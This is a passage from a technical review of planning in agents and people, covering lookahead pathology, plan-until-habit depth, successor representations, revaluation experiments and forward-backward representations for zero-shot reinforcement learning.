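If the player labels the two positions right after its own move, and guesses when the labels match, it picks the good move 90% of the time. Now suppose it looks one step further and labels the positions after each of the opponent's replies. A move counts as winning only if all ten of those positions are labeled as won. The good move passes this test only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time, because one wrong label is enough to fail it. The bad move passes 4% of the time. Both moves now look lost in most cases, so the player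 has to guess, and its success rate falls to 65%.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought together earlier explanations of the effect. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise the three conditions under which it was strongest:

- Each position offers many moves.
- Nearby positions often have very different values.
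- The evaluation function returns only a few distinct values.

The example has all three. If each move had two replies, and one of the replies to the bad move were losing, the success rate would fall only from 90% to 86%. A function with finer scores would also leave the player fewer ties to break by guessing.

Nau's result seemed to conflict with experience, since faster computers had improved chess programs by letting them search deeper. Most people who replied pointed out that nearby positions in a real game resemble each other, whereas the artificial games gave each final position an independent value. If each move instead adds to or subtracts from a running total, positions that share most of their moves end up with similar values, and the pathology disappears. Luštrek and colleagues suggested in 2005 that modeling the evaluation's errors realistically might be enough to remove it. In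 the example, if a mistake reversed the labels of all the positions after a move at once, looking further would raise the success rate from 90% to 95%.

These replies explain why the pathology is uncommon in real games, though Nau and colleagues found it in certain parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah.

#### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether *Monte Carlo tree search*, the type of search in AlphaZero, can fail in the same way. Each simulation in this search follows moves with high average scores or few visits so far, adds one new position to the tree, evaluates it and updates the averages along the path. The program thus scores a move by the average of the positions sampled after it, whereas minimax uses only the best line of play for both sides.

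Averaging over later positions can hide the difference between a winning move and a losing one. Suppose every position in a game has two moves, and a player who is winning always has exactly one that keeps the win. Starting from a won position, 75% of the positions two moves later are also won for that player. Starting from a lost position, 50% are, because the opponent may make a mistake. After four moves the figures are 69% and 63%, and after six they are 67% and 66%. A search spread evenly over deep positions therefore provides almost no information about which first move was right, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

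Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the pathology occurs in games like this, but only if the search puts very heavy weight on trying rarely visited moves. For a search of 1,000 positions, their proof requires the constant that controls this weight to be at least about 8,500, while a common choice is about 1.4. The proof therefore shows only that the pathology is possible. They also observed it in experiments on a range of artificial games, and these results are more relevant to practice.

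They also used Stockfish to check how closely chess resembles these games. In 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the winning player's alternatives to the best move would have lost the advantage. A mistake in some chess positions can thus be as damaging as one in the artificial games. But 400 simulations made AlphaZero and Leela much stronger, so the pathology can't be typical of their search in chess.

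#### Path-finding

The effect also occurs without an opponent. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), Bulitko and colleagues demonstrated it in 2003 on a small artificial search tree, and it later appeared in the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Explanations of the two-player version try to explain why theory predicts a problem that rarely occurs in practice, but in path-finding the problem does occur in practice.

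Researchers disagree about how to prevent the pathology. *Thinking Too Much* reports that Luštrek found it could not occur if estimates of remaining distance never exceeded the true distance and were consistent from one step to the next. Sadikov and Bratko found nearly the opposite in the eight-puzzle, where overestimates prevented the pathology. Neither result applied well to path-finding.

### Planning until habit takes over

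Chess programs search to some depth and then rely on a stored value, and people may do something similar. The two-controller model of Daw, Niv and Dayan lets either the planner or the cached values control an action. In a *plan-until-habit* scheme, the agent uses both for the same decision, simulating the first few steps and using a habitual value for everything after them. This is the same calculation as lookahead to depth $h$.

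*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) cites a 2016 study by Keramati and colleagues which found that people plan in this way, and that how far ahead they planned depended on time pressure.

Planning further ahead makes the total less dependent on the habitual value. If that value has variance $\sigma^2$ and the simulated rewards are certain, it contributes a variance of $\gamma^4\sigma^2$ to the total after two simulated steps and $\gamma^6\sigma^2$ after three. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, these are 66% and 53% of the original variance. Sezener and colleagues assume here that simulation is accurate, whereas Daw, Niv and Dayan assume that every step of search adds uncertainty.

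#### The value of one more step

Greater certainty is worth the extra computation only if it could change the decision. Suppose an agent is choosing between two routes, with estimated values of 10 and 9. Simulating one more step along the second route would show that its value is either 6 or 12, with equal probability. If it is 6, the agent takes the first route, as it would have anyway. If it is 12, the agent switches and gains 2. The extra step is therefore worth 1 on average.

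If the possible answers were 8 and 10 instead, the second route could never beat the first, and the extra step would have no value. Simulating the route that looks best can also be useful, because the agent may find that it is worse than the alternative.

Sezener and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rule for how far to plan and in which direction. At each stage, the agent calculates what one more step would be worth on each route it has simulated so far. It extends the route with the highest figure, provided that figure exceeds the cost of the time:

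$$\text{cost} = \bar{R}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the agent earns per unit of time, and $\epsilon$ is the time one simulated step takes. If a step takes one second and is worth 1 unit of reward, an agent that earns 0.5 per second should simulate it, because it gives up only 0.5 by doing so. An agent that earns 3 per second would give up more than the step is worth, so it should stop simulating and act.

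In a simulation, an agent using the rule planned from the middle of a 7 × 7 grid, with the goal in one corner. Without experience, it planned in all directions about equally. After some practice had given it rough values for each square, it planned mainly along routes towards the goal. The rule also accounts for the gradual change from goal-directed to habitual behaviour during training. As the habitual values become more certain, another step of planning is less likely to change the decision, so the agent plans less.

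These simulations mostly reproduce behaviour that psychologists had already observed. They show that one rule could explain several findings, but other rules might explain them too. The formal model is also limited to situations where the result of each action is certain.

### Do people adapt their depth?

Estimates of how far ahead people look vary widely, even for experts. Classic studies put the average for top chess players between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, but another study reported 13.8 for grandmasters. Russek and colleagues found that chess players think longer when a deeper search would find a better move, but thinking time doesn't measure depth directly.

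In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles that require a known planning depth. On a phone screen, people traced a path through a grid to collect up to eight gems, without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each puzzle and could undo their moves. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan two or more gems ahead.

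The researchers wrote eight versions of a simple planning program. The first looked for the shortest path through the next gem, the second through the next two, and so on up to eight. A puzzle's required depth was the smallest number of gems the program had to look ahead to solve it. The researchers then compared each version with the number of gems people collected before first undoing a move. The analysis covered 65 people who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

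In every group of puzzles, the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required was most often the best match for people's behaviour. People seemed to plan one gem ahead when that was enough, and up to eight when they had to. A planner that changed its depth from puzzle to puzzle matched their behaviour better than any planner with a fixed depth.

There are reasons to doubt this result. Planners that sometimes moved at random fitted people's choices much better, especially on puzzles that needed greater depth. Among these, the planner that adapted its depth was no longer distinguishable from one that always planned eight gems ahead. Inferring depth from success is also a problem. A planner with too little depth always fails, so a person who solves a hard puzzle at the first attempt will resemble a deep planner however they found the answer. The 65 people were also the more persistent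 members of a group of 160, and less persistent people might plan differently.

Other research supports the more modest claim that people limit how far they plan. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, asked people to find a hidden exit in a maze in as few steps as possible. The exit was equally likely to be on any unseen square, so people had to weigh the distance to each room against the number of squares it would reveal. Planning models that gave less weight to later costs explained people's departures from the best strategy better than models that weighted all costs equally. This weighting limits planning gradually instead of stopping it after a fixed number of steps. Kryven and colleagues could not rule out that people also misjudge quantities and probabilities.

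If people do match their planning depth to the problem, they need a way to decide how far to plan before they have a solution. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people may choose a depth from a rough impression of the puzzle, or may start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works. The second method wouldn't require judging the difficulty in advance. Recording where people look before their first move might help tell the two methods apart.

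## Successor representations: stored predictions of future states

An agent that simulates several steps ahead has to repeat the simulation at every decision. It can avoid most of that work by storing, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. If it also knows the reward in each state, it can calculate values without simulating the steps.

Dayan (1993) introduced this table of predictions, the *successor representation*, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. He argued that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall, for example, are close together but may lead to quite different places.

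### The successor matrix

The table is a matrix, $M$, with one row for each present state and one column for each future state. An entry is the expected number of visits to state $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows a given policy, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 if not. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward $R(s')$ for being in that future state, and adds up the results:

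$$v(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

This follows from the sum of discounted future rewards. Let $T$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy. The expected reward is $R$ now, $TR$ after one step and $T^2R$ after two. *Reward Bases* derives the result by regrouping the sum:

$$v = R + \gamma TR + \gamma^2T^2R + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots)\,R = MR$$

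Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's presence in its current state. The regrouping separates where the agent goes ($M$) from the rewards ($R$), so $M$ stays correct when the rewards change, as long as the policy stays the same.

Suppose the agent in the parcel building chooses each door by tossing a coin, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the right junction it reaches room C half the time, one step later, so the entry for room C is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. From the entrance it reaches each room a quarter of the time, two steps later, so the entry for each room is 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.2025.

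| Present state | Left junction | Right junction | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| Left junction | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Right junction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the parcel in room C, the left junction has a value of 0 and the right junction has a value of 0.45. The earlier calculation gave the right junction 0.5 because it counted a reward on the next step in full, whereas this formula discounts it once. This shrinks all the values by the same factor, so the agent's choices don't change.

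If the parcel moves to room A, the agent only has to change two numbers in $R$. The left junction is then worth 0.45 and the right junction 0. An agent that knows which junction each door leads to will go left at once, even though it has not walked that way since the parcel moved. An agent that stores a separate row for each action in each state does not need this one step of lookahead.

The matrix takes more memory than a list of values. The parcel building has seven states, so $M$ has 49 entries, and a maze with 100 states needs 10,000.

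The predictions also depend on the policy that produced them. Suppose the reward is 1 in room A, 0 in room B, and 0.6 in each of C and D. The coin-tosser's matrix gives the left junction a value of 0.45 and the right junction 0.54. An agent using these values goes right and gets 0.6, although it could have gone left and chosen room A.

### Learning the predictions

An agent can learn $M$ from experience, without a transition model. It uses the same rule by which a model-free agent learns its stored values. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, that rule is

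$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,[R(s) + \gamma v(s') - v(s)]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The quantity in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes a step of real experience. To learn the column of $M$ for some state $j$, the agent replaces the reward with a count of visits to $j$:

$$M(s,j) \leftarrow M(s,j) + \alpha\,[\mathbf{1}(s=j) + \gamma M(s',j) - M(s,j)]$$

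Each column is therefore the value function of an agent that earns 1 whenever it is in state $j$ and nothing anywhere else.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the matrix starts with a 1 for each state's prediction of itself and 0 elsewhere. On its first run, the agent goes to the right junction and then to room C. The junction's entry for C rises from 0 to 0.09. The entrance's entry for C stays at 0, because the junction's entry was still 0 when the agent arrived there. The entrance's entry rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.0081, only when the agent next walks from the entrance to the right junction. Predictions of room C therefore spread back one state at a time, and only when the agent moves between the two states involved.

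This is a serious weakness when the building changes. Suppose a corridor connects each entrance door to its junction. The right corridor's entry for room C is 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.405, and the left corridor's is 0. A builder then reroutes the passages so that the left junction leads to C and D and the right junction to A and B. Someone carries the agent to each junction many times and lets it try the doors there, which corrects the rows for the junctions. The rows for the corridors stay the same because the agent has not walked through either corridor since the change. Back at the entrance, with the parcel still in C, the agent compares 0 for the left corridor with 0.405 for the right one and takes the right corridor, although the left one now leads to C.

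In the original building the agent would have gone left, because one step of lookahead would have reached the junctions and their corrected rows. With the extra level, one step no longer reaches them. An agent that searched a transition model all the way to the rooms would find the new route after the same visits to the junctions.

### Latent learning and detours

Psychologists studied these two kinds of change long before Dayan's paper. In *latent learning* experiments, an animal explores a maze without reward, and the reward appears later. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe the classic results of Blodgett and Tolman. Rats that explored a maze without food made no visible progress, but when food appeared at the goal 3 to 11 days later, they did better than rats that had not explored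 the maze. In a *detour* experiment, the reward stays in place but a barrier blocks the usual route.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both tests in mazes on a grid of 100 squares, with 500 runs for each method. In each test, the agent learned about a change only at the place where it occurred. They then examined its values immediately to see which route it would take from the starting point.

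To test latent learning, the researchers let each agent explore the maze for 25,000 steps without reward. They then placed it on the goal square 20 times and rewarded it there, without letting it walk there from another square. One agent, which used one-step lookahead with ordinary stored values, raised the value of only the goal square, so its values gave it no direction from the start of the maze. Another agent also looked one step ahead, but calculated its values from a stored successor matrix. The matrix already contained predictions of how often each square led to the goal, so the agent found the shortest route immediately.

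Both agents failed the detour test. After they had learned to reach a reward, a wall appeared on their route. The researchers put each agent on the square next to the wall 40 times and let it try to get past. As in the smaller corridor example, the successor agent corrected the row for that square but not the rows for the squares leading up to it, so it would still have walked into the dead end.

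#### Recomputing the matrix

Russek and colleagues then gave the agent a transition model and let it recompute the whole matrix before each decision. The series for $M$ has a closed form, much as $1 + x + x^2 + \dots$ equals $1/(1-x)$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1:

$$M = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

Once the agent learns that one square no longer leads to the next, the calculation updates every row to reflect the change. The agent now passes both tests, but each choice requires more computation.

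It still fails another test, *policy revaluation*. The agent practised going to a reward of 10 from two starting points, and then a reward of 20 appeared in a corner it had learned to avoid. Although the agent experienced the new reward directly, it would still have gone to the smaller one from one of the starting points. This is because the matrix $T$ combines the layout of the maze with the agent's past choices, which almost never led to that corner. In the parcel building, an agent that has always gone to room C would have the same trouble if the parcel moved to room D, because it would predict no visits to D, even from the junction next door.

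A full planner avoids this by assuming the best action at every simulated step instead of the usual one. Russek and colleagues did not allow that, because they assumed the brain predicts states first and then brings in rewards. The limitation therefore comes from a hypothesis about the brain, not from the mathematics.

#### Updating by replay

Their last method does the extra computation between decisions. The agent stores individual moves, replays them at random and updates its predictions as if each move had just happened. For each replayed move, it assumes that it would next take the action that now looks best, regardless of what it did next at the time. After 10,000 replayed moves, it passed all three tests. An agent can also use replay to update stored values directly, without a successor matrix, and the table includes this method for comparison.

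| Method | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead with stored values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored successor matrix | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Matrix recomputed at decision time | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Matrix updated by replay, enough time | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Matrix updated by replay, too little time | Passes | Fails | Fails |
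| Stored values updated by replay, enough time | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stored values updated by replay, too little time | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Replay needs time between learning about a change and acting on it. It also can't supply a value for something entirely new. Russek and colleagues give the example of tea jelly, which people can judge from general knowledge. They think this judgment requires some computation at the moment of choice.

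#### Why the differences are categorical

Russek and colleagues call these tests categorical because no setting of the learning rate or the discount factor lets a failing method pass. Raising the learning rate doesn't change a row that receives no update. A correct first choice after a detour is therefore strong evidence that the agent isn't relying only on a stored matrix, if luck and exploration can't explain the choice.

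Failure is weaker evidence, because the wrong settings can make a capable method fail. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) simulated successor agents that adapted to changed rewards if they discounted the future steeply, but failed every test if they discounted it only a little.

Rats that pass a devaluation test may likewise be using stored predictions rather than a step-by-step model. Contingency degradation cannot replace a detour test, because the animal experiences the new contingency while pressing the lever and can relearn the action's value from that experience.

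### Evidence from animals

Good evidence on how animals handle detours is surprisingly scarce. Russek and colleagues describe the original results of Tolman and Honzik as "quite mixed". Later studies found that animals took the shortest remaining route after meeting a barrier, but they had walked to the barrier from the usual starting point. They could have updated their predictions along the way, so a stored successor matrix might have been enough to choose the route. Some animals also use a shortcut they discover along their route, though exploration or a view of the goal might explain this.

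How a rat explores also affects what it learns. Menezes and colleagues cite experiments by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for the same amount of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. After food was added, the rats that had finished at the food site learned fastest, and those removed from arbitrary places still learned faster than rats that had not explored. Predictions that depend on past behaviour could explain why it mattered where exploration ended.

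Menezes and colleagues reproduced this order in simulations, using neural networks to learn the successor representation. For agents that had finished at the future goal, the researchers also replayed extra moves from the goal to itself, to represent the time rats spent confined there. These extra moves may account for some of the simulated advantage.

### Revaluation experiments with people

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared how people respond to changes in reward and changes in transitions. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. A person first learns that picture 1 leads to picture 3, then to 5 and a large reward, while 2 leads to 4, then to 6 and a small reward. The next stage starts from pictures 3 and 4, without showing 1 or 2. Either pictures 5 and 6 swap rewards (*reward revaluation*), or 3 now leads to 6 and 4 to 5 (*transition revaluation*).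 The person then chooses between 1 and 2.

The right answer switches from 1 to 2 in both cases. A planner should get both right, and an agent with only stored values should get both wrong. An agent with a stored successor matrix should succeed after the change in rewards but fail after the change in transitions, because its row for picture 1 still predicts picture 5. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted less well to changed transitions than to changed rewards. Neither planning nor a successor representation could explain the results alone, but a mixture of the two could. Russek and colleagues cite clearer evidence for planning from a study by Simon and Daw, in which people's choices in a changing maze fitted model-based learning better than a stored successor matrix.

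A planner that learns rewards faster than transitions would also do better after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions. Momennejad and colleagues suggested using policy revaluation to distinguish the explanations, since it changes only rewards and this planner should pass it.

Musial and colleagues ran all of these tests online with 520 people, half of whom had high-risk drinking habits. The participants moved through ten states in a virtual apartment or bar and collected cash or drinks. They learned the best of four routes, started again from partway along and experienced a change, then chose from the beginning without feedback. A control condition measured how often people switched routes without a reason to.

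The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment usually adapted when rewards changed, but when transitions changed, they switched no more often than in the control condition. The standard successor account predicts that they should fail at policy revaluation, but they did about as well at it as at ordinary reward revaluation.

One explanation is that these people learned their predictions under a random policy and didn't update them afterwards. The task began with four forced choices that took them down each route once. A matrix learned this way resembles the coin-tosser's, which has an entry of 0.2025 for every room in the parcel building, so a new reward in any room changes the value estimates. An agent that learned its matrix while always going to room C would have an entry of 0.81 for C and 0 for the other rooms.

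A planner that is slow to learn transitions remains a serious alternative explanation, since it produces much the same pattern. A version of the random-policy account that predicts visits to only a few important states fitted people's choices somewhat better. People also answered faster after changed transitions (529 milliseconds on average) than after changed rewards (576), which is hard to explain if they were simulating routes in both cases. Musial and colleagues favoured the successor account, combined with some model-free learning. But they devised the random-policy version after seeing the results, and they accept that the data can't rule out the planner. In the bar, both groups of drinkers seemed to rely less on such predictions and more on model-free values.

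#### Switching between predictions and planning

In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) followed the choices of a hundred people over hundreds of trials. People looked for treasure by choosing one of two islands and then one of two boats there. On separate trials in between, a random boat came to them, with or without treasure. Since nobody had chosen an island on those trials, any effect on the next choice of island had to come from some knowledge of which island each boat belonged to.

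A planner values an island by its better boat, whereas an agent using the successor representation values it by the boats the agent usually picks there. Suppose the usual boat gives a reward 85% of the time on the left island and 67.5% on the right, and the other boats give one 15% and 32.5% of the time. If the two boats on each island swap their chances, the usual boats now give a reward 15% and 32.5% of the time. An agent that still predicts its old choices then prefers the right island, but a planner stays with the left, where the other boat now gives a reward 85% of the time.

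People used both the successor representation and planning. The successor representation had an estimated weight of 0.604 after changes that left the better boat on each island the same, but only 0.336 after changes that reversed which boat was better, with planning making up the rest. People seem to rely less on stored predictions when those predictions become unreliable. The estimated weight fell for 93 of the 100 people, though the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average and may make people look more alike than they are.

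### One learning mechanism?

Russek and colleagues wanted to explain how similar brain circuits could produce both habits and flexible choices. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes this as a long-standing mystery, because the usual model-free and model-based algorithms look so different. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble the prediction error in the rule for stored values. Let $\delta$ be that error, and let the brain represent state $s$ by a set of inputs $x_i(s)$, each with a weight $w_i$. The value and the learning rule are then

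$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(s), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i(s)$$

If the only active input is the one for the current state, each weight is a stored value and the animal behaves habitually. If the inputs are the current state's row of the successor matrix, the weights come to represent the rewards of individual states, and the animal can adapt when those rewards change. Russek and colleagues place the habitual version in the dorsolateral striatum and the flexible one in the dorsomedial striatum, which fits the effects of damage to these areas in rats.

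The proposal shows how one rule for learning about reward could serve both kinds of behaviour, but the brain also has to learn the matrix $M$. The rule for learning $M$ has the same form as the rule for learning values, except that it needs a separate error for every future state, and dopamine seems better suited to carrying a single number. Russek and colleagues suggest that the brain might instead learn $M$ by strengthening links between states that occur close together in time.

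Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, found some support for a different process, in which the learner also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent states. They reanalysed an experiment in which people saw 1,500 cues in a row and pressed the matching keys as fast as they could. The cues followed a random walk through a hidden network, and people responded faster to cues they expected. The rule for $M$ moves predictions back one state per visit. After the sequence A, B, C, a learner with a trace links A to C immediately, whereas one without a trace needs another move from A to B.

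People responded about 30 milliseconds faster to cues they would expect if they had learned through a trace. A matching test for the step-by-step rule found no clear effect, but it had only about a sixth as many observations and could have missed an effect of the same size. Kahn and colleagues concluded that people learn mainly through traces, but did not rule out the step-by-step rule. A simple tendency to expect recent cues predicted response times better than the successor representation did, although combining the two predicted them best.

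The link from habit to full planning is weaker still. A shared rule for learning rewards explains why an animal adapts when its food changes, but detours require a transition model or replay as well. Kahn and Daw discuss another way to connect stored predictions with planning, *linear reinforcement learning*, which uses one formula for both. In their task, with $p_i$ as the usual probability of choosing boat $i$ and $r_i$ as its estimated reward, the value of an island is

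$$v = \lambda \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{r_i/\lambda}$$

Suppose the boats are worth 0.85 and 0.15 and the person has chosen them equally often. If $\lambda$ is 1, the island's value is 0.56, close to the average of 0.5 the successor representation would give. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the value is 0.84, close to the 0.85 a planner would give. The second calculation involves $e^{85}$, a number with 37 digits, so on this account planning takes more resources because it requires greater precision. This formula reproduced the main results of the island task, so the mixture people showed there need not come from two separate systems.

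## Policies that take the goal as an input

A stored successor matrix lets an agent adapt to new rewards, but its predictions assume that the agent keeps behaving as it did before. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as part of its input, so it can behave differently for each one:

$$a = \pi(s, g)$$

A simple example is the four-row table for setting 2 of the parcel building, which takes the name of the parcel's room as the goal $g$ and returns the doors that lead there. This agent is *retargetable*, because a new goal description changes what it does without retraining, but it never compares one route with another. Wentworth's general-purpose search is also retargetable, so retargetability alone is not evidence of search.

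A trained network can replace the table and respond sensibly to goals that resemble those in its training. It is trained to reach many goals, with a reward for each success. Early attempts rarely succeed, so programmers often use *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a place the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that an agent trained to reach single states cannot represent goals such as "go to the nearer of these two targets" or "get there without passing through the kitchen". This doesn't matter if every task consists of reaching one state, and in that case Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, considers ordinary goal-reaching the better choice.

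### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, described a task by how much each kind of event is worth. A list of features $\phi$ records what happens at each step, such as picking up a certain type of object, and a list of weights $w$ gives the worth of each feature. The reward is the product $\phi \cdot w$. The *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They give the value of the action for any weights:

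$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

If each feature marks a visit to one state, this is the same calculation as with a successor matrix. Features also work when there are too many states to list.

These predictions still depend on the policy, so Barreto and colleagues store them for several policies and combine them by *generalised policy improvement*. For each action, the agent finds the highest value that any stored policy would give it, then takes the action with the highest result:

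$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Suppose the agent in the parcel building has stored two policies, "always left" and "always right", with one feature for entering each room. After the left door, "always left" leads to A and "always right" leads to B. After the right door, they lead to C and D respectively. With rewards of 1 in B and 0.5 in C, and a discount factor of 0.9, the left door has a value of 0.9 and the right door 0.45. The agent goes left, then right, and reaches B, although neither policy alone leads there from the entrance. If it had stored only "always left", the left door would have had a value of 0 and the agent would have gone to C.

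Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, as long as the stored values are exact. They also limited how far it can fall short of the best policy for a new task. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. An agent should do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved, but the guarantee weakens quickly as tasks diverge because the factor in front is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

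In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The values of the three types of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Successor features gave more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies, which gave about twice the return of ordinary model-free learning. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm practised reaching four targets and also improved at reaching eight others. The features were based on the distances to all 12 targets, so the programmers had built the test tasks into them, which makes this second result less impressive.

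### Forward-backward representations

Generalised policy improvement takes longer as the number of stored policies grows. Touati and Ollivier avoid this by making the task description select the policy directly, and their method also learns its own features without any rewards. It trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, which each return a list of $d$ numbers. Training adjusts them until their product predicts where the agent will go:

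$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

$M$ is a successor matrix with a row and a column for every pair of state and action, and $\rho$ is how common each pair is in the training data. The *task vector* $z$ also has $d$ numbers, and each $z$ has its own policy $\pi_z$. When a reward function $r$ arrives, the agent converts it to a task vector by averaging over the data:

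$$z = \text{the average of } r(s',a')\,B(s',a')$$

Multiplying the predicted visits by the rewards then gives the value of each action as $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$, and the agent takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

The task vector appears twice in this formula. As an input to $F$, it selects the policy whose future $F$ predicts, and in the product it represents the rewards. If $F$ and $B$ are exact, $\pi_z$ takes the best action under its own value function. One-step lookahead can't improve such a policy, so it is optimal by the policy improvement theorem.

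In the parcel building, let $B$ output four numbers that mark which room a step enters. With the parcel in C, the task vector is $(0,0,1,0)$, up to a scaling factor. $F$ predicts that going right and then following $\pi_z$ leads to C, so the right door is worth 0.9 and the left door 0. If the parcel moves to D, the task vector becomes $(0,0,0,1)$ and $F$ predicts that the same door leads to D. A single successor matrix learned on trips to C could not make this second prediction.

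People can also build task vectors by hand. The vector for reaching a target is the target's $B$ vector. Subtracting multiples of the $B$ vectors for forbidden places makes the agent avoid them, and adding the vectors for two targets sends it to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier's agents completed both kinds of task in mazes and in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. In the game, their best version reached chosen positions about as well as a goal-conditioned network trained with hindsight experience replay. That network did not learn without hindsight experience replay.

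*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *instant extraction* for methods whose computation at decision time doesn't grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. Forward-backward representations qualify, but generalised policy improvement doesn't, because it checks every stored policy. The paper distinguishes this check from planning because the check only selects among learned behaviours. The parcel agent's route to B makes that distinction less clear, since the agent combined two policies into a route that neither would have produced alone.

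### Rewards that don't fit

A finite task vector can't distinguish every reward. If a reward is uncorrelated with $B$, its task vector is zero and the agent ignores it. Low-dimensional vectors also make nearby places hard to tell apart. In a small maze, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped next to its goal when $d$ was 25.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proved that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of state and action. With fewer, the error in the predicted values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. The parcel building has three places with a choice of two doors at each, so it needs at least six numbers. Four were enough in the example only because the reward depended just on the room. But this is a worst case, and about 100 numbers were enough for navigating *Ms. Pac-Man*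 from screen images.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the method can have difficulty converging, because $F$ depends on the policies and the policies depend on $F$. Their simpler version predicts the future under the fixed policy that collected the data, then takes the best action based on those predictions. This is a single step of policy improvement and may not be optimal even with perfect training, but it improved average performance by 24% across ten simulated control domains.

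Every method's flexibility seems to introduce some error. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a four-room maze small enough to compute every error exactly. The methods had similar total errors from different sources, such as storing too few policies or using features that could not express the reward.

Some aims don't correspond to any sum of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should use both equally often. For any fixed rewards, always choosing the better action is optimal, so the standard method may never produce an even mixture. Their version also learns randomised policies, and at test time it searches for a task vector that serves the aim.

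### Training data and search at test time

Most of these methods train on random task vectors. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, showed why this gives a weak training signal. When the vector has many dimensions, a random direction has little to do with anything the agent can do, so good and bad behaviour earn nearly the same reward. Doubling the number of dimensions without adding to the range of possible behaviour halves the expected variance in reward. When they instead took task vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour, performance on new tasks improved by 20% on average.

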